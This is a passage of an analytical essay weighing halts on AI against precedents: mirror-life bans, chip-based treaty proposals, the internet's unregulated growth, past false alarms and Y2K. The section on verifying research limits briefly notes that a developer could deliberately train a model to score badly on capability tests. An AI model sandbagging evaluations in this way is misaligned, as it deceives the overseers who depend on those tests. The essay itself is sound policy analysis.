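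Statements have come faster than laws. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that scientists, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal at a conference in 2025, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's research funder, it says, only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours a code of conduct and voluntary commitments as steps towards government policy. Some signatories of the appeal write in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because it is hard to see who could stop a determined person once the technology exists.

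The firmest step so far came on 20 July 2026, when the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms and gave agencies 180 days to write detailed guidance. Stopping private work would need a new law. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, no government had passed a law against such research as of September, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet. There is probably still time to act. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates that the ability to create mirror life is perhaps ten to thirty years away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

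The same American policy also shows how a narrow ban can widen. It mentions mirror organisms in a footnote to a much wider ban on experiments that make any biological agent more dangerous. Researchers will find it harder to tell whether an experiment would make a pathogen more harmful than whether it would build a mirror organism. Huxiu reports that officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier order, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the new policy could be too lax or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

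It is less clear which of the steps leading to the organism should be halted. Some scientists want to stop at an enabling step well short of a living cell, and WHO says that discussion continues about which technologies, if any, to avoid. A ban on only the finished organism gives up almost nothing, but may come too late to enforce. The earlier the halt, the safer it would be, but the more useful chemistry it would rule out.

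### Chips in place of uranium

Advocates of halting AI want to aim the halt at the most capable general systems rather than the whole field. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would allow medical AI to continue under supervision if it avoids "dangerous generality". They add that a halt could permit more AI work as inspectors get better at checking what chips are doing.

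Gyges objects that AI has no equivalent of uranium, so inspectors would need to control something else, most obviously specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that AI chips do resemble uranium in being dual-use (having both peaceful and harmful uses), expensive, countable and supplied through a concentrated chain. But chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect, and a trained model's weights are digital files that anyone who obtains them can copy, so nobody could lock up a dangerous model again after a leak as they could a stolen canister of plutonium.

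Gyges also gives some evidence for the other side, noting that the computers for a large training run would not fit in a basement and that maybe five companies do frontier research. Those facts make a halt easier to police, but they may not last, since Gyges concedes that much more efficient algorithms or computers are plausible.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict AI training by controlling chips. It would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which training needs approval, and roughly two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. A hidden cluster under the chip limit could therefore carry out training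 that needs approval without getting it, but it would struggle to train a model above the ban without many more chips.

Better algorithms weaken this barrier. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the same ban would no longer prevent it. A bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material regardless of further research, but a better algorithm lowers the amount of computation that is dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency lower the limit to compensate. Scher and colleagues would also limit research under their treaty and check compliance through inspections, interviews and whistleblowers.

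Restricting research on algorithms makes the halt considerably broader. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the test ban forbids anyone to study nuclear physics, because fissile material is hard enough to get. The parallel-technology objection applies more strongly to a halt that covers ideas as well as chips, although such a halt would still leave most of computer science alone. Scher and colleagues say they aim to restrict only research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine their proposed treaty. It is uncertain whether the restriction can stay that narrow, and the tuberculosis projects are a reason to doubt it.

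Inspectors also cannot measure how dangerous a model is in the way they measure uranium enrichment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can yet put an upper bound on what an AI can do. It suggests, as an example of a workable rule, that programming code make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such rules target the ability to automate AI research, which is probably the most useful ability to single out. But they limit the danger only indirectly, and a developer could train a model to score badly on the tests deliberately.

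*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows a different part of the nuclear regime. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty stops members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not meet the IAEA's safeguards. Under the proposal, countries could likewise buy large numbers of the most advanced chips only after accepting checks. This would give governments a reason to join, as access to reactors did, but by itself it would control who may build powerful AI without halting its development.

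Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons accepts that comparing AI company heads to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, usefully draws attention to how much power company heads hold over AI. But a company head releases a model to the public, and the harm comes later, when other people use it for attacks. Nothing in the nuclear world resembles such a release. The analogy can also encourage faster development instead of restraint. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI.

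This criticism applies to regulating AI like a stockpile of warheads. It is weaker against a halt on training, which would take effect before there was anything to release, and Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats. The nuclear record is more discouraging about getting countries to agree, since Baruch's plan failed even when only one country had the bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist.

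### If AI drives most growth

In a later essay, Barnett argues that even a halt confined to AI would have broad effects. Advocates often say they favour technology and growth, with AI as the only exception. In simple growth models, AI that could substitute for human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then produce most innovation and most improvement in living standards, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology. Barnett compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most of the others would later depend on it.

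If the models are right, a great deal of economic growth is at stake. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year is about 1.2 times its original size after ten years, and one growing at 20 per cent is more than six times. The countries that renounced nuclear weapons and the scientists who renounced mirror life kept nearly everything useful in their fields. But AI that can do all human work may be both the source of Barnett's growth and what advocates of a halt most fear. If so, no limit on chips or training runs will prevent what they fear and still allow the growth.

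Barnett's argument raises B, the benefit of going ahead, and so raises the chance of disaster at which a halt becomes worthwhile. If B is worth a tenth as much as avoiding extinction, the threshold is about 9 per cent, and if B is worth half as much, it is 33 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should therefore take the lost growth very seriously. The lost growth makes little difference to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction nearly certain and answer that people killed by a superintelligence cannot enjoy its benefits. A halt that ended once AI was safe would also only postpone the growth, although people who died in the meantime would never share in it.

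The electricity comparison assumes that today's AI is like electricity in 1880, with nearly all its uses still to come and no way to reach them without better models. A reader of Barnett's essay disputed this, writing that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, growth would rise well above 5 per cent a year as people adapted existing AI to things like robotics. Barnett was very sceptical and asked whether the reader was assuming that a pause would not affect work on general-purpose robots.

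The reader thought current AI was intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining problems were ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and perhaps making chips that use less energy. The reader expected robots to replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030, even if a pause began by 2027. Barnett was confident they would not, even without a pause. He pointed out that most advocates of a pause propose to limit the supply of chips, which robot developers also need. A shortage of data holds robotics back more than a shortage of computing does, but developers get much of their data from simulations, which use a lot of computing. He therefore expected a pause to slow robotics, though less than it would slow language models.

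How much a halt would slow robotics depends on its design. Cutting the number of chips would raise their price for everyone, as Barnett says. The treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly controls what people do with chips, so a robotics company could in principle run simulations in a monitored facility and train its models below the cap. But the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient chips, which the reader's forecast partly relied on. Nobody knows whether a capable general-purpose robot needs a model above the cap.

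## The internet

Like electricity in 1880, the internet began as one technology among many, and much of the economy later came to depend on it. Almost nobody wishes that governments had halted it. The argument for a halt needs testing at two moments. The first is 1969, when the American military's research agency, ARPA, switched on the ARPANET, which grew into the internet. The second is the 1990s, when the government opened the internet to business.

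### Fears about the first network

ARPA had modest aims for the Arpanet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*, Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, thought that linking the computers of the researchers it funded would help them work more efficiently. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), Alex McKenzie of BBN, the contractor that built the network's switching computers, recalls that nobody there in 1969 expected a worldwide commercial network. They thought they were building a prototype, and that somebody would learn from their mistakes and build a better network.

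Specialists already worried about security. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, warned a computing conference that people could eavesdrop on shared computers, tap their lines and steal their files, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network. Willis Ware, of RAND, then led a government task force on the problem. Valeros (2026), in *The WARE Report (1970)*, admires a diagram in the task force's 1970 report for sketching the full range of threats. The task force concluded that existing technology could not secure a system that people without security clearance could reach over unprotected lines.

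Some of the warnings were more practical. According to Xconomy, computer scientists at a 1972 seminar debated whether messages should carry credentials, because the researcher Peter Denning wanted to know who or what was trying to get into his computers. In 1973 the engineer Robert Metcalfe warned ARPANET's users about easily guessed passwords, such as their initials or a row of keys. He also complained, in the text reprinted by the anti-spam group CAUCE, that people were posting the network's dial-in numbers like those scribbled on phone booth walls.

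These fears were about theft, spying and privacy. No specialist appears to have described a way for the ARPANET to end humanity, though the idea that people might lose control of machines did exist. In the Canadian hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca, Bourgon pointed out that Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two founders of computing, had thought about how to control a system much smarter than people. Good published his account of such a machine in 1965, but he gave no reason to fear a network that let researchers share computers.

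### The Morris worm and the fears of the 1990s

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the copies piled up until machines were too slow to use. The usual rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Timberg (2015) describes the network engineer David Clark chairing a meeting when the news arrived, and another engineer admitting that his company was responsible for one of the flaws the worm exploited. Programmers at several universities found a way to stop it within a day or so, and ARPA's successor soon paid for a permanent emergency response team.

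The worm multiplied like neutrons in a chain reaction, but it used up only computer time. People still began to worry about what a deliberate attack could do to power grids, banks and telephones. In October 1997 a presidential commission on infrastructure reported that the means to attack were spreading, although it had found no evidence of an impending attack that could cripple the country.

One worry about computer networks came closer to a risk of human extinction. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan asked his generals whether this could really happen, and issued a directive on computer security the next year. The worry was serious, but the danger came from the warheads, and a government could reduce it by keeping launch systems off public networks.

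The other idea came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he listed several ways that intelligence greater than ours might arise. One was ordinary AI, and another was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". He thought human extinction was a possible result, but his fear was about superintelligence in general rather than the internet in particular, and he did not explain how a network would wake up.

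Bill Joy was well placed to judge the dangers of the internet. He helped found the computer company Sun Microsystems and had put the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system on the internet for the Pentagon. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans extinct, but Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, did not include computer networks among the mortal dangers. He wrote that runaway copying on a network "at worst" disables a machine or takes down a network, whereas runaway copying by robots or engineered organisms could do great damage in the physical world.

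### Thierer's case

Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the objectors' full case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), which contrasts two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, inventors may not proceed until they prove that their invention will cause no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they may proceed unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and society deals with other problems as they arise.

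Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trial and error. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who must know the outcome before they try something will never try anything. Wildavsky added that trying nothing new is also dangerous, because existing hazards go on causing harm.

Thierer treats the internet as a test of the two defaults. According to a 1982 handbook for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sending email over the ARPANET for commercial profit was illegal. Thierer thinks the officials behind the ban meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. After the government lifted the restrictions in the 1990s, online shops, search engines and social networks quickly followed, and nobody needed permission to start one. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, cites official figures showing that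 the digital economy produced $2.41 trillion in 2021, or 10.3 per cent of American output, and supported eight million jobs. These totals include much besides the internet, but the internet's share is clearly very large.

He compares this with broadcasting and telephones, where companies needed licences. At a hearing in 1959, people laughed at an economist's proposal to auction radio frequencies, and regulators didn't hold such auctions until the 1990s. Thierer asks readers to imagine the same regulators in charge of computers in the 1950s. If they had licensed only the room-sized machines that seemed capable of serious work, the personal computer might have arrived much later.

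Thierer wants the same default for AI, and others still make similar arguments. Truth on the Market's *AI Entrepreneurialism and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (2025) credits laws that encouraged experimentation for the commercial internet, among other successes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thierer in arguing that legislators often act before they have good reason to.

It is harder to say how much of the internet's success came from American policy. a16z, a venture capital firm, summarises Thierer's view that regulating first kept other regions from producing such innovation. But the United States also had ARPA's money, leading universities, a large domestic market and plenty of venture capital. China censored the internet heavily and still produced giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, although they benefited from American inventions and from barriers to foreign rivals. Thierer's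 point about proof does not depend on this dispute. In 1970 the government's own experts concluded that nobody could secure an open system, so a rule requiring proof that a network would cause no harm would have prevented anything like the modern internet.

### What the policy did, and the rules that remained

Thierer's main exhibit is the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton administration published on 1 July 1997. Eighteen federal agencies contributed to it under Ira Magaziner, a presidential adviser. According to Wiley Rein's *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act. In the text, the White House set out five principles:

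1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments must be involved, they should keep the law predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
4. They should recognise the internet's unique qualities and not assume that rules for telephones and broadcasting fit it.
5. They should help commerce to work across borders.

The Framework was policy, not law, but Clinton directed agencies to follow its principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). Congress did more to change companies' legal risks. Section 230, part of a 1996 telecommunications law, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. In 1998 Congress also blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet.

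Law always applied to the internet, as Thierer acknowledges. Computing had no special regulator, but it was subject to contract law, the courts and consumer protection agencies. Morris was convicted under a 1986 law against computer intrusion. Section 230 did not protect anyone from federal criminal law or copyright claims. The Framework calls government action against online fraud appropriate and warns that officials might have to step in if industry failed to protect children's privacy. Congress passed laws on children's data and digital copyright the following year.

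Software companies needed government approval to export strong encryption, because officials feared that criminals and foreign states would use it to hide their messages. The Clinton administration had loosened these controls by 1997 but kept many of them, and wanted systems that would let police recover the keys with legal authority. The government therefore restricted one part of the internet's technology in advance, for a stated danger, while leaving people free to start websites. American companies complained that foreign rivals would sell the encryption instead, and the government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

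### Running the argument on the internet

If the mere possibility of extinction justifies halting a technology, it would have justified halting the ARPANET, because nobody in 1969 or 1997 could have ruled out that computer networking would lead to extinction. The same reasoning would have justified halting printing.

McKenzie's recollection is a further problem for the possibility version. If the network's builders had weighed its benefits against a remote chance of catastrophe, they would have counted some time saved for researchers and left out nearly all of its later benefits. People can often imagine a disaster from a new technology more easily than its uses. Any rule that compares foreseen benefits with foreseen dangers will therefore tend to block too many technologies. This counts in favour of AI too, since its best uses may also be ones nobody has thought of.

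The likelihood version of the argument would not have ruled out the internet, because nobody had described a mechanism that made extinction likely. Ware and his colleagues described mechanisms only for theft and spying, and Vinge described no mechanism.

The likelihood version also applies only where there is no second try, and the internet allowed many. The weaknesses Ware's report described were largely theoretical in 1970, according to Digital Trends' *This 1970 memo outlined every cybersecurity threat we face today* (2016). They became real over decades, and the Morris worm came 18 years after the report. In February 2000 attackers overwhelmed Yahoo, eBay and other websites with traffic. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, so Joy's "at worst" was too optimistic. Fraud, ransomware, online abuse and mass surveillance grew alongside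 the useful parts of the internet but, like the attacks, left people alive and able to respond.

Responses to the internet's faults were often poor. In 2000, Times Higher Education reported that Steve Lukasik, a former head of ARPA, had told an audience of internet developers that nobody was in charge of protecting the network. He said its builders had deliberately avoided the question of security to get the job done. Some of the original weaknesses may never be fixed, because so many systems depend on the old design. The internet's history is therefore weak evidence that people will repair a technology's faults once it has spread, since it shows only that the delay in repairing these faults was tolerable.

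Thierer's exceptions come close to the likelihood version. He accepts that precaution may make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives restrictions on uranium as an example. He mostly attacks the demand for proof that a technology will do no harm at all, whereas advocates of halting AI mainly want proof that it will not kill everyone. Both sides could agree on the rule and still disagree about whether AI meets its conditions. The requirement that harm be immediate matters because waiting until a danger is only a year away could leave too little time to stop it.

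Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, does not think these conditions justify a pause in AI. He expects most countries to refuse one, and he warns that blocking innovation could itself create existential risks by depriving people of protective technologies. The internet offers little evidence on either point, because no one seriously proposed halting it worldwide. According to *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, the most important risks from new technology may not have appeared yet, which is another reason not to rely on the internet's record.

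### Was the internet a step towards dangerous AI?

A harder form of the objection is that the argument would condemn the internet for helping to produce AI, even if the internet is not dangerous in itself. Developers trained modern language models on enormous amounts of internet text, and Aaronson describes GPT as closer to "the embodied spirit of all the words on the Internet" than to a self with goals of its own. Developers also depend on networked data centres and reach their customers online. If AI is a mortal danger, the ARPANET was one of the steps that led to it, as were the transistor, the video games that paid for early graphics chips, and perhaps writing. An argument that condemned all of these would be absurd.

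Joy noted that a sequence of "small, individually sensible advances" can add up to great power and great danger, and he worried that he was himself building tools for a technology that might replace our species. He wanted people to give up some lines of research but kept working on software, though he said he could imagine a day when he would be morally obliged to stop. Sid Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, thought Joy had no good place to draw the line. Karin (2000) asked "Why name only these?" and pointed out that computers had already created hard moral problems. But his example was privacy, which gives no reason to count computers among the threats to human survival.

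Defenders of a halt already reject stopping everything that leads to danger. Thierer quotes Bostrom's view that stopping technological development altogether would require something close to an end to invention everywhere. Bostrom prefers "limited curtailments", which slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Neither he nor Joy gives a rule for how far back in the chain of technologies to intervene, but a defender could propose halting the last step at which the dangerous use can still be separated from other uses and people can still stop.

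The reason for such a rule is that halting earlier sacrifices more benefits and usually adds little protection. Stopping the ARPANET would have deprived people of email, online medicine and everything else the internet made possible. Stopping only the training of the most capable AI systems leaves all of that in place and, if it works, prevents the same disaster. The nuclear treaties similarly control enriched uranium and plutonium but not physics research.

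Halting the network would reduce the risk of extinction if a later halt to AI might fail. If building the network raises the chance that people will one day be able to build dangerous AI by 5 percentage points, the chance that they then fail to halt it is 50 per cent, and the chance of extinction if they go ahead is 20 per cent, halting the network lowers the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2). That is too little to justify stopping the network if its benefits are worth even a hundredth as much as avoiding extinction. Building it in 1969 would also have only slightly raised the chance that people could one day build dangerous AI, because British researchers were already developing a similar network and somebody would probably have built an internet anyway.

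These figures are illustrative, and hindsight changes the result. Someone who now believes that the internet was essential to modern AI, that no halt will succeed and that AI will almost certainly kill everyone should probably wish that nobody had built the internet. Nobody could have applied that reasoning in 1969. People still have the option of halting AI 57 years later, although doing so may have become harder now that so many companies and customers depend on computing.

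A defender must also find the last separable step before people have taken it. Thierer doubts that this is possible for AI, because computing power and data are easy to obtain and have many harmless uses. His point is weaker for the largest training runs, which need far more chips than ordinary users own. As better algorithms reduce that number, a halt would have to start earlier, closer to ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues would already restrict some research into chips and training methods, so their halt covers some of AI's precursors. They can justify this only where a limit on training alone would fail.

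## False alarms about earlier technologies

Specialists in 1969 did not expect the ARPANET to end humanity, but many opponents of a halt to AI believe that somebody has predicted the end of the world for nearly every new technology. In December 2024 the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said this about trains and electricity. A record of such false alarms would be a reason to discount the latest one, but it would not show that the argument for a halt proves too much.

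### The sceptics' lists

The science journalist Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists four failed prophecies:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century.
- In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s.
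- In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75 per cent of animal species would be extinct before 2000.
- In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, leading to war, starvation and possibly human extinction.

Bailey concludes that people should be skeptical of fears about AI. James Lewis argues much the same in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Lewis recalls that the New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964. He also recalls that writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, though it now has eight billion and obesity is widespread.

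Ehrlich and Ripley were badly wrong, and their mistakes are a fair warning about confident experts. Other examples are weaker. Lewis mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, pointing out that Covid-19 killed seven million in three years. But that is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far off. The two sceptics also disagree about Russell's subject, nuclear weapons. Bailey counts fear of nuclear extinction as a failed prophecy, while Lewis calls them the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

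Lewis writes that the question is not whether people who believe in an AI catastrophe are right, "since they are not", and spends most of the essay explaining why they believe in it. Films about nuclear war and the competition for attention online may well make people too ready to believe in such catastrophes. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

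### Counting the alarms

Feifer (2018), who made a podcast about old panics over technology, spent years reading warnings about dozens of inventions and concluded that the effects are almost never as bad as people predict. In 1852, for example, a doctor reported that reading novels had driven someone incurably insane. But Feifer studied inventions that people now take for granted. This leaves out the ones they came to regret, such as asbestos, cigarettes and leaded petrol, where early warnings turned out to be right.

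Hansen and Tickner made a more systematic check in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They gathered 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions to health or environmental dangers. About a third turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third the science was still unsettled, as with the long-term use of mobile phones. Only four met the definition of a false alarm. In one, the American government set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and 40 million people had the vaccine before it became clear that no epidemic was coming.

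Four is too low a count of false alarms in general. Hansen and Tickner, who favour precaution, counted a case only if a government had acted on the fear and scientists were later fairly sure that the danger did not exist. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. The study does establish that critics' lists of false alarms include many real dangers.

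In October 2025 the blogger algon33 argued in *the doomers were right* that many old warnings were accurate. Opponents of easier divorce said it would lead to much more divorce, and it did. In an essay on fears about coffee, Scott Alexander writes that kings worried coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them. Later generations often fail to notice that such predictions came true, because they don't mind the result.

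Whether those alarms were false therefore depends partly on one's values, and many people are glad of both divorce and the revolutions. The examples make past alarmists look less foolish, but they help little in judging a warning of extinction, because they concern losses that people lived through and got used to.

### Trains, electricity and Eugène Huzar

Guo's remark prompted a writer who favours AI safety to look for people who had expected trains or electricity to end the world. The writer searched informally, mainly through web searches and a long exchange with the chatbot Claude, and found lesser fears. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain and caused outbreaks of madness. After a lineman died in the tangle of overhead electric wires in 1889, New Yorkers reasonably demanded that companies bury them. Where people did fear the end of the world,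 as in the lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, most specialists disagreed with them. The writer had expected this result, and such a search can easily miss cases.

Ben Landau-Taylor, a sceptic about AI doom, comes to nearly the same conclusion in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the age of early railways and electric light. Some intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice. He dates the popular fear from the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air.

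*Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* (Fressoz, 2007) describes the career of Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer. In 1855, a few weeks before a great exhibition of machinery opened in Paris, Huzar published *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World through Science"). He thought that scientists learn only from experience, so they cannot foresee what increasingly powerful inventions will do. He feared that billions of tons of carbon dioxide from factories, railways and steamboats might disturb the world's harmony within a century or two, that removing so much coal might tilt the Earth's axis and, worst of all, that somebody might invent a substance that could set fire to the oceans. Every major French periodical reviewed the book, and it had gone through three editions by 1865.

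Scientists replied that these fears were unfounded. Huzar answered that scientists should have to prove canals, mines and deforestation harmless before anyone went ahead, and he wanted a world council to license such projects. His demand is very close to the possibility version of the argument for a halt, and it would have stopped much of the industrial revolution. Huzar was right to wonder about carbon dioxide, but he had no way to tell that this worry was sounder than the one about the Earth's axis, and a rule that treats the two alike is not much use.

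Huzar shows that some people feared a technological apocalypse before 1914, but one popular author is weak evidence that people have feared one from every technology. The sceptics have a better case for the past century. Landau-Taylor describes a series of expected apocalypses, from bombing and fallout to overpopulation, pollution and global warming, that followed a similar pattern. Intellectuals first show that something could destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Others then use much looser assumptions to describe vividly how it might happen within a decade or two. Most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years. Landau-Taylor thinks fears about AI are following the same pattern.

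If so, the popularity of those fears is weak evidence that they are true. But Landau-Taylor also observes that people usually stop fearing an apocalypse without anyone refuting the main argument for it, so a fear can fade while the danger remains. Few people now lie awake worrying about nuclear war, though thousands of warheads still exist. The Palladium essay ends by recommending that people judge each prediction on its technical merits, since technology's power to destroy has kept growing.

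The writer who looked into trains asked on Twitter for examples of specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. None of the replies clearly qualified, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic to AI safety. The closest was an unconfirmed report that a protest group had once said any model trained with more than 10^23 operations risked causing extinction, a level developers had already passed. The writer accepted that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years, it will be fair to say the AI safety community cried wolf.

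### The year 2000

The Y2K alarm is harder to classify because the fault behind it was real. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so from 1 January 2000 they could treat the year as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail, and some worried about accidental missile launches. Programmers spent years repairing old code, and very little went wrong. This may be because the repairs prevented a disaster or because the danger had always been small.

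*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion and defends it as necessary. Hundreds of faults did occur, including delayed Medicare payments, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange. More may have gone unreported. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, says in the Deseret News article *Bennett Disbands Panel on Y2K Bug* that many organisations abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

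Sceptics can point to the countries that did much less. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, the same committee had warned in September 1999 of possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. Afterwards it admitted some surprise at how little had happened abroad. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* attributes the good luck of developing countries and Russia to their lighter dependence on computers, but this explanation fits Italy less well. The senators suggested that countries which started late could copy repairs others had already worked out. They also acknowledged a very large error in the forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail, two to three thousand times the 0.001 per cent that tests pointed to late in 1999.

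Nobody did the research that might have settled whether the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Slate's *was y2k a waste* complains that the Senate committee avoided any deep inquiry into the question and that no other body looked into it later. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that members of a House subcommittee decided the government's $8 billion had not been wasted, partly because companies had also spent heavily. But companies could have made the same mistake as the government.

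The Y2K repairs probably prevented a great deal of expensive disruption, though the worst forecasts would probably have been wrong even without them. Y2K therefore belongs only partly on a list of false alarms. Such lists are hard to make because a danger that people prevent looks afterwards like one that never existed. Y2K is a limited guide to AI, both as an example of a danger averted and as an example of exaggerated fear. Programmers knew exactly what the fault was, when it would occur and how to fix it, and no specialist appears to have expected it to kill everyone.

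### What to compare AI with

Forecasting from a track record requires a reference class, the group of past cases that the new one supposedly resembles. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that "technology" is too mixed a group. It includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, and their average effect is a poor guide to the next invention. She adds that people who praise technology's record tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without holding the world back. She thinks calling AI a weapon, or an alien mind once it is capable enough, is as accurate as calling it a technology.

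One of her readers agreed that the details of AI matter but defended a presumption in favour of technology that strong enough evidence can override. The reader pointed out that most people presume lying is wrong without believing that every lie is. The reader also suspected that many people are too pessimistic about whatever is new, while happily using what was new ten years ago. If so, the presumption helps correct that bias.

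This reasoning is sensible, and it allows more caution than it seems to. Suppose that one technology in a thousand could end humanity, and that the evidence about a new one is a hundred times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds that it is dangerous then rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9 per cent. The technology is still probably safe, but hardly anyone would accept a 9 per cent chance of extinction. Elmore's reader similarly expected AI to turn out well but thought the existential risk far too high.

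People can know a lot about a technology before it exists, as Frisch and Peierls did about the uranium bomb. This answers another reader, who argued that nobody has the evidence to place human-level AI in a narrower class than technology as a whole because nobody has built it yet. Alexander makes the point in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* with a more extreme case, in which Osama bin Laden is setting up a laboratory to make a supervirus and protests that exaggerated fears of progress have killed far more people than progress has. One can reply by pointing out who he is and what the laboratory is for.

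The bin Laden example is easy to judge because everybody agrees about what he wanted and what a supervirus would do. AI companies want to sell useful products, and people disagree about whether their systems would escape control. Alexander is right that one may judge a case on its own evidence, but an advocate of a halt still has to show that the evidence about AI is strong.

A narrower class of past cases is not always a better guide, either. In 1976 American health officials believed that no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. According to Hansen and Tickner, this was one of their reasons for trying to vaccinate the whole country against a new strain that year, but that strain did not cause a major epidemic.

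A reasonable reference class for AI is dangers that specialists investigated as possible ends of humanity, with a mechanism they could describe. The class is small, and much of it consists of ignition of the atmosphere, strangelets, black holes, nuclear war and mirror life. Physicists addressed the first three by calculation, while nuclear war and mirror life remain dangers. The class contains no long run of false alarms, and no run of correct ones either.

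### Why the record contains no extinctions

As with nuclear war and the colliders, people can only look back on a history they survived. So no list of past predictions of human extinction could include one that came true, however dangerous the technologies were.

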